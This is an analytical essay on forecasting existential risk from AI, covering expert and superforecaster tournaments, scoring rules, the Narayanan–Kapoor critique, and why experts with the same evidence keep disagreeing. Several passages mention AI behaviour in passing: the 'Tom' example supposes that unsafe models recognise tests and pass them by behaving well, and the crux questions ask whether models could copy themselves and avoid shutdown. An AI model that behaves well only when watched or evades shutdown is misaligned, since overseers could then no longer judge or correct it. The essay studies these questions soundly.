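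Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference between them. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

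Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. When cues are weak, a formula has an advantage because it applies them the same way every time.

The institute's most important result for extinction is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various long-run risks. The best forecasters included both worried and calm people, so their accuracy gives a minister little reason to favor either view. Suppose half of a panel puts the risk at 10 percent and half at 0.1 percent, and accuracy is unrelated to which estimate they give. If she keeps only the most accurate quarter, about half of them will still say 10 percent and half 0.1 percent.

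Defending the method by counting only the AI questions, where the experts did better, has two weaknesses. First, all four outcomes in the table reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people thought, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Second, the domain experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where that made them less accurate. A general tendency to expect progress would explain both results without any special insight into AI. Someone could also predict the gold medal and still be wrong about whether better systems will be dangerous.

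Accuracy on 38 questions had almost no correlation with the odds forecasters gave for extinction, but a sample that small doesn't rule out a modest real correlation. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. Even a clear correlation could reflect temperament rather than knowledge, because someone who expects little change in anything will score well in quiet years and also give low odds of extinction.

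### Paying people for honest answers

If organisers can't use track records to identify the right expert, they can at least try to make every expert careful and honest. When events will eventually settle a question, they can use a "proper" scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which rewards forecasters for stating what they believe.

If a forecaster believes an event has a 10 percent chance and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090, where lower is better. Saying 2 percent would raise it to 0.096, and saying 30 percent would raise it to 0.130. Some sensible-looking scoring rules would instead give her a reason to misreport her belief. If the organisers scored her on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, she would expect a score of 0.18 by saying 10 percent and only 0.10 by saying zero.

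All of this requires an outcome, so for questions without one, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate with each other, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. The hope is that she will expect the other team to be skilled and to work hard, and will conclude that the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right one.

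In June 2021 the researchers tested the idea on nearly 1,300 members of the public, who forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win money for a good Brier score, another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group could win only by lottery. On a standardised scale where lower is better, median accuracy was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which also reflected how well people judged their own uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring.

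So the method can make people try harder on questions where trying helps. Whether it also makes them honest depends on what they expect the other team to answer. Suppose the organisers pay $100 minus one dollar for every squared percentage point between a forecaster's answer and the other team's median. One forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 10 percent but expects the median to be 2 percent. If she answers 10, she is eight points away and can expect $36. If she answers 2, she can expect the full $100. The payment doesn't depend on her own belief about the risk, so she does better to answer 2. This is true even if she is unsure about the median, because her uncertainty lowers both expected payments by the same amount.

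Karger, Monrad and colleagues built a model in which people also care about the truth for its own sake. If α stands for how much she cares about the truth and π for how much she cares about the prize, she will answer

(α × 10 + π × 2) / (α + π)

percent. With equal weights she says 6, which is neither what she believes nor what she expects others to say. The model does lead to honest answers when each person expects the others' average to match her own best estimate. The researchers defend that assumption by recommending forecasters with strong records, since nobody has a reason to expect a biased answer from a team known to be accurate. For oil prices three weeks ahead this is a good defence. For extinction the only available records come from questions like those scored in 2025, and accuracy on those was unrelated to views about long-run risk.

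Some participants do adjust their answers. In a second study, two teams of a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how thirteen policies would affect American deaths from Covid. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they said the differences were small.

In the extinction tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the forecasters most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. This mistake probably made their answers more honest, because they saw less reason to shade them downwards, but it also lowered their reciprocal scores. An organiser who used those scores to pick the best forecasters would have marked them down for misjudging other people's views, which has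 no bearing on whether their own view of the risk was right.

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, took a different approach that doesn't reward people for joining the majority. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* explains that the method uses what respondents know about other people's knowledge. Each person chooses one of several answers and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. In the formula Prelec published in 2004, someone who chooses answer *k* receives

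log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

where x̄ₖ is the share of people who chose *k*, ȳₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, yⱼ is her own prediction for answer *j*, and α is a positive weight. The part before the plus sign is high when her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The part after it rewards good predictions. It is zero if she predicted every share exactly and negative otherwise.

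Suppose experts say whether the risk of extinction from AI is above 5 percent. They all predict that 20 percent will say yes, but 30 percent do. Those who said yes score log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41 using natural logarithms, and those who said no score log(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. With α set to 1, everyone also loses the same 0.03 for the imperfect prediction, so the minority still scores higher.

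Prelec's scoring method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks the risk is high will usually give a higher estimate of how many people think so than someone who thinks it is low. She therefore expects her real opinion to prove more common than the average prediction, which is what the method rewards. Prelec proved that if everyone else answers honestly, she does best to answer honestly too. The proof assumes many respondents who started from the same prior and differ only in the evidence they have seen since, which may well not be true of experts on AI risk.

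### An error that everyone shares

Neither method can catch a mistake that all the respondents make. If every member of both teams believes 2 percent when 20 would be the better estimate, everyone matches the other team's median and collects the full prize. With Prelec's formula, if all the experts say the risk is below 5 percent and predict that everyone will say so, they all score zero on both parts, whether they are right or wrong.

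In the Covid study, the two teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the thirteen policies had a correlation of 0.83, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues took as an encouraging sign of stability. Some of the ranking held up fairly well. Later research also rated contact tracing and bans on large gatherings among the weaker measures, but it rated stay-at-home orders much lower than the teams had, who ranked them as the best single policy. Both teams were wrong about the number of deaths. Their combined median was 280,000 American deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but the country reported nearly 379,000 in 2020 and another 317,000 by the end of September 2021. The death counts revealed this error, which comparing the two teams' forecasts would not have exposed.

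Prelec and two colleagues later found a way to correct some majority errors by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 65 percent of a crowd say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average they predicted that 75 percent would, then "no" is surprisingly popular. It is also correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. The method works because some people know the answer and expect most others to get it wrong. It would help with a question about AI that a few insiders could answer, such as whether a company trained its model on a public test, but not with a question about extinction by 2100, because no group knows the answer.

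### Should governments use the numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, as car insurers do, but no cases are similar enough to extinction caused by AI. People have suggested the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species, but neither helps much in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. She can instead calculate from a theory. Astronomers combine the two approaches for asteroids, since they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are and how much damage they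 would do. Nobody has a comparable theory of technical progress and politics. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and point out that the tournament's participants, despite their effort, mostly speculated about superintelligent AI as other people do.

A good record would support a forecaster's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that records can't reveal skill with very small probabilities. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one always states it while the other never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes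 confident mistakes more severely, about a hundred million would be enough.

Those enormous figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck with the questions far outweighs the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. That is still hundreds of times as many as the tournament asked.

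They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change everything are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both suspicions are reasonable. Their argument about the logarithmic score is less convincing. They say it pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range, because a forecaster who says zero and turns out to be wrong gets an infinitely bad score. But if a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, her overall probability is the average, about 5 percent. Reporting that number gives her the best expected score, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

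Narayanan and Kapoor make a political argument as well as a statistical one. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number without a method behind it doesn't qualify. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, where a forecaster's track record is meaningful evidence. They want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development that make sense only if it is large.

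In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger replies that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. People who hold congressional hearings on AI already assume that the risk is large enough to discuss, but it is very hard to find anyone who states their starting belief. A published forecast gives people something to disagree with. He compares it to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s.

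A simple calculation supports his argument. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1 percent. A government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if its ministers refuse to discuss probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgment about the risk when they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on the essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

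But economists in the inflation surveys find out every few months whether they were right, which can't happen with forecasts of extinction. And the calculation shows what a government would have to believe to refuse the precaution, not whether that belief is true. If the threshold is a 1 percent risk, the median AI expert in the tournament would buy the precaution and the median superforecaster would not, and the 2025 scores give no reason to side with either. Narayanan and Kapoor advised readers who insisted on using the numbers to prefer the superforecasters, because past research had found them more accurate than domain experts, but the 2025 scoring removed most of the support for that advice. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median for extinction should not go into a cost-benefit calculation as though somebody had measured it. Their case against restrictions is weaker, because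 it also depends on how large the risk is.

Regulators have meanwhile moved towards numerical estimates of risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define them. Nuclear engineers have had methods for estimating risk since 1975, when a study for the American regulator broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. This approach works when engineers can list the ways a machine may fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so for general-purpose AI, and they add that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts.

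### Simulated experts

An organiser who runs out of experts can repeatedly ask a language model to answer as one. We can at least measure how well these models forecast. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes a test of 1,000 regularly replaced questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. On a sample of these questions in 2024, expert forecasters were more accurate than the best model.

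Models have improved enormously since then, but even one that beat every superforecaster on questions that close within a year would have no track record on extinction, just like the best human participants in 2022. Training can't solve this problem, because developers can't reward a model for accurate forecasts without outcomes to compare them with.

A panel of simulated experts also has fewer independent opinions than members. A model learns what an AI researcher would say largely from what AI researchers have written, so it is likely to reproduce their shared mistakes along with their knowledge. If the errors of any two simulated experts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging a thousand of their forecasts removes only a fifth of the error variance of a single forecast. Averaging the forecasts of ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 would remove well over half. Reciprocal scoring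 would work especially badly, because if both teams were copies of the same model, each could predict the other's median almost perfectly without any information about AI risk.

Models have one advantage over human forecasters, because a developer can control what information they are trained on. A model trained only on text written before 1990 could forecast the following thirty years, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately, provided that no later text had slipped into the training data. They could then see whether accuracy over one year predicts accuracy over thirty, which they can't learn from the 2022 tournament until the 2050s. The test would still fail for extinction, because humanity survived those thirty years and a forecast of zero would again get the best score.

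## Why experts with the same evidence go on disagreeing

The participants in the extinction tournament argued for four months and finished about as far apart as they began. Two theorems seem to imply that this shouldn't happen to rational people arguing about facts. Both theorems are correct, so the explanation must lie in their assumptions.

### Two proofs that disagreement should fade

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have learned different things. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

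The theorem holds because a rational person's probability is itself evidence. Suppose two testers both start at 50 percent that a model is safe, and each privately runs a different test. One gets a result three times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, and moves to 75 percent. The other gets equally strong evidence that the model is unsafe, and moves to 25 percent. When they exchange probabilities, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is without seeing it, and both return to 50 percent. If both had reached 75 percent, their combined evidence would give odds of nine to one and both would move to 90 percent, whereas averaging would leave them at 75.

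In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered people who start with different priors and then watch the same stream of data. If these people agree about which outcomes are possible, their predictions of what comes next will almost surely converge. Suppose two engineers estimate how often a model fails at a task. One starts as if she had already seen 1 failure in 10 runs, and the other as if he had seen 9 in 10. They then watch 1,000 runs together and count 300 failures. Her estimate is now 29.8 percent and his is 30.6, so the gap between them has shrunk from 80 points to less than one.

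### Where the assumptions fail

Experts on AI don't share a prior. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 project that brought together eleven sceptics about catastrophe from AI and eleven people who were worried about it. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Logic alone does not rule out either starting point.

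Common knowledge is also hard to achieve. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any one member can act alone, mentions doubts about identical priors and adds that people may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge. Colleagues can read the number in a published forecast, but they can't tell from it whether the forecaster reasoned well or shaded the number, as some of the Covid forecasters admitted doing.

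Few experts would give any outcome a probability of exactly zero, so agreement on what is possible seems easier to reach. But evidence can have almost as little effect on a tiny probability as on zero. One of the sceptics, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Claire, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.0000001 percent. Evidence a million times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't would raise her estimate to only 0.1 percent.

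The merging theorem also requires a great deal of shared data. AGI will arrive only once, so forecasters can't learn from repeated trials as engineers do when they run a model a thousand times. Most of the data that would bring forecasters to agree about the year 2100 will come too late for the decisions that depend on their forecasts.

### One test result, two conclusions

Suppose two experts, Nadia and Tom, both give a 50 percent chance that a new model is safe. It then passes a safety test. Nadia thinks that safe models pass this test 90 percent of the time and unsafe ones 30 percent of the time. Her new probability is

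0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 percent.

Tom agrees about safe models, but he thinks that unsafe models recognise tests and behave well during them, so they pass 95 percent of the time. His new probability is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49 percent.

Nadia and Tom both started at 50 percent, saw the same evidence and reasoned correctly, but they are now 26 points apart. They had never agreed on how likely each test result was. A common prior in Aumann's sense must cover that too, so they did not have one, even though their starting estimates matched.

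More tests of the same kind can make things worse. If the model passes ten times in a row, Nadia becomes almost certain that it is safe and Tom drops to 37 percent. Suppose they go on to 1,000 tests and the model passes 950. Nadia is now practically certain that the model is safe, because 95 percent is much closer to 90 than to 30. Tom is practically certain that it is unsafe. The merging theorem can't help them, because Nadia had ruled out in advance that an unsafe model could pass so often. Had she given Tom's view even a 1 percent chance, the same 1,000 results would have brought her round to it. (If the model had passed only 900 times, both would have concluded that it was safe.)

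In practice, nobody knows the pass rates this precisely. If safe models might also pass 95 percent of the time, repeating the test will never distinguish them from unsafe ones.

Tom's worry has some basis, because some recent models recognise when someone is evaluating them. This makes Nadia's 30 percent harder to defend without further evidence, but it doesn't show that Tom is right about this model, because a safe model can notice a test as easily as an unsafe one. Researchers could gather more evidence by deliberately training unsafe models and counting how often they pass the test, although Tom might reply that models that became unsafe by accident would behave differently.

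### Eight weeks of organised argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2023 project because critics had offered simple explanations for the tournament's deadlock. Perhaps the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments about AI, or the wrong experts had taken part. So the institute chose eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasons well. It found the worried participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the organisers picked people for disagreeing, the size of the gap between them is not evidence of expert opinion in general.

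The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers counted extinction and any collapse that kept the human population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years.

The sceptics were given more to read, and most attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where both were expected to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

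After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the worried group's from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the worried participants had lowered their forecasts and none had raised theirs. But three of those six gave policy responses as their reason, when governments and the public had just begun to react to GPT-4, so part of the small convergence came from the news rather than from the sceptics. The groups also remained far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, which the worried group put at 32 percent and the sceptics at 1 percent. Their disagreement therefore wasn't only about whether a few people would survive.

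Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the first claim on the worried group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. That omission may be important, because the claim concerns whether survival or extinction is the outcome that needs explaining.

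Participants in such projects often change their minds little, even when they can run experiments. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, though many came away with a better idea of when each theory applied. They had all finished or nearly finished their projects, so the record would probably look worse if it included abandoned ones. Unlike experts who disagree about the year 2100, they could also design a study together and look at the results.

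### How to calculate what a crux is worth

Participants in the 2023 project were asked to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) ranks questions about the future of AI by their value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. This depends partly on how likely the person thinks an event is, so a question about a dramatic event can still have a low value. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic would raise her estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. But she gave such incidents well under a 1 percent chance,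 so she expected to learn almost nothing from finding out whether they would happen.

The calculation starts with a measure of uncertainty called entropy. For someone who gives an event the probability *p*, it is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when she is certain either way and largest at 50 percent. The value of a crux *C* for a person's view of the ultimate question *U* is her uncertainty now minus the uncertainty she expects to have once she knows the answer:

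H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U if C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U if not C))]

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 percent. Her uncertainty, measured as entropy with base-10 logarithms, is 0.217 now and will average about 0.213 afterwards. The reduction of roughly 0.0045 made this a good question by the project's standards, but it is about 2 percent of what she would learn from being told whether the catastrophe will happen.

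McCaslin and colleagues tried to find better forecasting questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters, mostly about what would change their minds. The researchers used the answers to write 75 questions. Eight highly skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of extinction by 2100. The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. Among questions that close by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

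That is a large improvement on a very low base. The best question in the comparison, about whether AI would cause many deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffective response, was worth 6.3 percent as much as a perfect answer. The most informative popular question was worth 0.28 percent. The factor of nine is rough, because it comes from only eight forecasters making quick judgements about unlikely events, but it suggests that most questions on forecasting sites have little bearing on the long-run dispute.

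### How much of the gap the cruxes would close

Both sides can learn something from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each crux would reduce disagreement between a sceptic and a worried participant. The crux that would reduce it most was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

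The report works through the case of a sceptic called Blake and a worried participant called Yael. They began 22.7 points apart, at 0.2 and 22.9 percent. If the evaluators found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5 percent and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4 percent and the gap would narrow to about 19. Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael gave it 31.5, which the researchers combined into 22 percent. The expected gap is therefore

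0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and get a slightly larger reduction of 5.35 percent, or 1.2 points. Either way, the best question they found would leave about 95 percent of the disagreement in place. It would help mainly if nothing alarming happened and the worried side relaxed a little.

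The groups also cared about different events. The table shows the median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 that each group said it would give if certain events happened by 2030. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 6% | 0.1% |
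| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI, acting on its own, heavily influences a democratic election | 20% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |

News about alignment research would change the worried group's views a great deal but wouldn't change the median sceptic's at all. Sceptics would mostly need to see AI do something harmful before they changed their minds. The worried group would hardly change their views if an AI swung an election, perhaps because they already expected that sort of behaviour.

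On some questions, the groups could not agree whether an event would make them more or less worried about catastrophe. The organisers asked whether global economic growth would exceed 15 percent in any year before 2070. The median worried participant thought this 43 percent likely, and the median sceptic 2 percent. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried, eight said less, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that the AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. This is the same problem that Nadia and Tom had, and it also divided people within each group.

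Progress in mathematics would have done little to bring the groups together. The median sceptic gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median worried participant gave 10 percent. If AI did solve them, the sceptic would still put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.1 percent, and the worried participant would put it at 20 percent. So the proofs of 2026, which surprised many forecasters, probably didn't resolve much of the disagreement between people like these.

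Rosenberg and colleagues offer several reasons why questions about 2030 explain so little of the disagreement. Forecasters can't learn very much about the following seventy years from seven years of evidence. There may be better questions that nobody has thought of. And someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't expect to be persuaded of a much higher one without contradicting herself. If she thought she had more than a 10 percent chance of moving above 1 percent, her estimate would already have to be higher than 0.1 percent.

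The researchers add that they did not ask how people would react to several surprising events together, so a run of events might close more of the gap than these figures suggest. People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. The worried participants mostly said that particular policies wouldn't change their views much, yet some lowered their forecasts during the project when governments started to take notice.

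### Near agreement over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about longer periods and other kinds of harm. The organisers defined three bad outcomes: AI causes extinction, halves the human population, or pushes average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. These are the median probabilities that at least one would happen.

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
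| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows needn't add up to the total, because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.)

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The worried group put the probability at 88 percent and the sceptics put it at 90 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. The sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy such systems widely.

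It would be a mistake to read too much into the figures of 40 and 30, because they combine extinction with outcomes that people could recover from, and nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. A government should also respond very differently to a danger twenty years away than to one four hundred years away. Still, the comparison shows that much of the dispute is about how soon and how suddenly things will happen, which are factual questions even though nobody can look up the answers.

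### Which outcome needs explaining

Many of the sceptics thought extinction would require a long chain of events. Somebody has to build a superintelligent system, it has to acquire dangerous goals, people have to fail to stop it, and it has to succeed in killing everyone. If there are five steps and each has a 30 percent chance, the chance of all five is about 0.2 percent. Many of the worried participants thought instead that humanity survives only if a series of things go right. If five things have to go right and each has a 90 percent chance, the chance that at least one fails is 41 percent.

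Both calculations are correct, so checking the arithmetic would not help. A participant, Teshi, called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". They differ in what they assume will happen if nobody does anything special, and the history of technology and the history of species seem to support different assumptions. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it would be more extraordinary for AI to end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years or for humans to go on living safely beside something more intelligent.

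The worried group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI, but they have little evidence for that because they asked these people only about AI. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever kind of argument they normally prefer. The researchers say they would like to test whether the difference appears in other debates.

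A much larger study of public arguments also found that most of the dispute is about facts in the broad sense. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into individual premises, then looked for the points where optimists' and pessimists' reasoning split. On existential risk, 40 percent of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about current facts and 11 percent about values.

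The AI researcher Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they make different predictions about AI. LeCun thinks that advanced AI will arrive gradually and that good AI systems will help to contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that self-modifying systems can't be made permanently safe and that humanity won't get a second chance.

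Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said in public, which may differ from what drives their opinions. They cite the 2023 project as independent support, because months of conversation would have given participants a chance to reveal hidden values. That support is weaker than it seems, because participants were asked almost entirely for predictions and had few occasions to disagree about values. The podcast study is better evidence on this point, because its guests could argue however they liked.

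### Taking one dispute apart

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy tried to model a single disagreement, a published exchange between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is more optimistic about superintelligence. They identified three points on which the two differ: whether humans could find out what an AI values, whether humans could build an AI with values they would approve of, and whether an AI might arrive at such values by itself.

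The researchers put these points into a model of how a superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, and found that the choice of expert can greatly change the estimated risk. To see why, consider a simplified version in which a catastrophe requires all three safeguards to fail. Someone who gives each failure an 80 percent chance will put the risk at 51 percent, and someone who gives each 30 percent will put it at 2.7 percent. Neither person holds an extreme view about any one safeguard, but their estimates differ by a factor of about nineteen.

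Baum and his co-authors also asked how tightly people should confine such a system. The best answer depended on the balance between the first two points: how well people can judge an AI's values and how well they can shape them. A funder can use a model like this to see which of Bostrom and Goertzel's differences matters most to a decision, but not to settle which of them is right. Researchers can at least study the first two differences in existing systems, while the third is much harder to study before such an AI exists.

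### Should a colleague's disagreement change your mind?

Besides the evidence about AI, Nadia knows that Tom, who is as intelligent and well informed as she is, drew a different conclusion from the same test. Philosophers disagree about how she should respond.

Those who hold a conciliatory view say Nadia should move towards Tom's view. In David Christensen's well-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. It would be odd for either to stay confident, since each has as much reason to think she made the mistake as to think her friend did. Defenders of a steadfast view, such as Thomas Kelly in his early work on the subject, reply that the evidence itself is what matters. If Nadia assessed it correctly, Tom's error gives her no reason to abandon the right answer. But people who have made a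 mistake usually feel just as sure of their answer as people who haven't.

The conciliatory view is convincing for restaurant bills because the friends know each other's track records, but nobody has a relevant track record on AI risk. Adam Elga, who defends giving equal weight to peers' opinions, also observes that people in complicated disputes often disagree about many connected questions and so don't regard each other as peers. The 2023 participants behaved this way. A sceptic called Gus, asked about alignment researchers becoming less worried, said, "They seem to think very differently to me".

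Both groups would have paid attention to people they already trusted. The most informative question about 2030 was, for the sceptics, whether superforecasters would become more worried and, for the worried group, whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable for one person, but it can mislead a group. If ten sceptics all change their minds because one respected colleague did, an organiser sees eleven changed minds that rest on only one new piece of evidence.

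A commenter on the institute's summary thought that the worried side had the stronger duty to give way. He argued that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments. He added that AI safety researchers have more to lose by admitting that the risk is small, because they would have to give up the idea that their work is among the most important in history. His argument has some merit, but the tournament's first scores weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters on AI.

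Even people who want to compromise have to decide what number to settle on. The average of the project's two final medians, 0.12 percent and 20 percent, is about 10 percent. The geometric mean of the odds, which the researchers used for Blake and Yael, gives 1.7 percent. Participants could therefore all agree to compromise and still disagree by a factor of six about the result.

A compromise would not answer the question either. If Nadia and Tom both settled on 62 percent, they would still disagree about how often unsafe models pass the test, so their estimates would differ again after the next result. They both want to release only safe models and mean the same thing by "safe", so their disagreement is entirely factual. It can still persist through any number of interviews, because each already understands the other's reasons and neither knows the true pass rate for unsafe models.

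## Disagreements about what the question means

Suppose now that Nadia and Tom no longer mean the same thing by "safe". Nadia calls a model safe if it does no harm when people use it as intended, while Tom also requires that a determined criminal couldn't misuse it. They could agree about everything the model will ever do and still disagree about whether it is safe. A disagreement like this, about what a word means or which cases it covers, is conceptual. If an organiser asked them both for the probability that the model is safe, they would give different numbers, and no further test of the model would resolve the difference.

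### Banning the disputed word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about the meaning of some expression in it. He takes his first example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. The dispute ends once people separate the two meanings.

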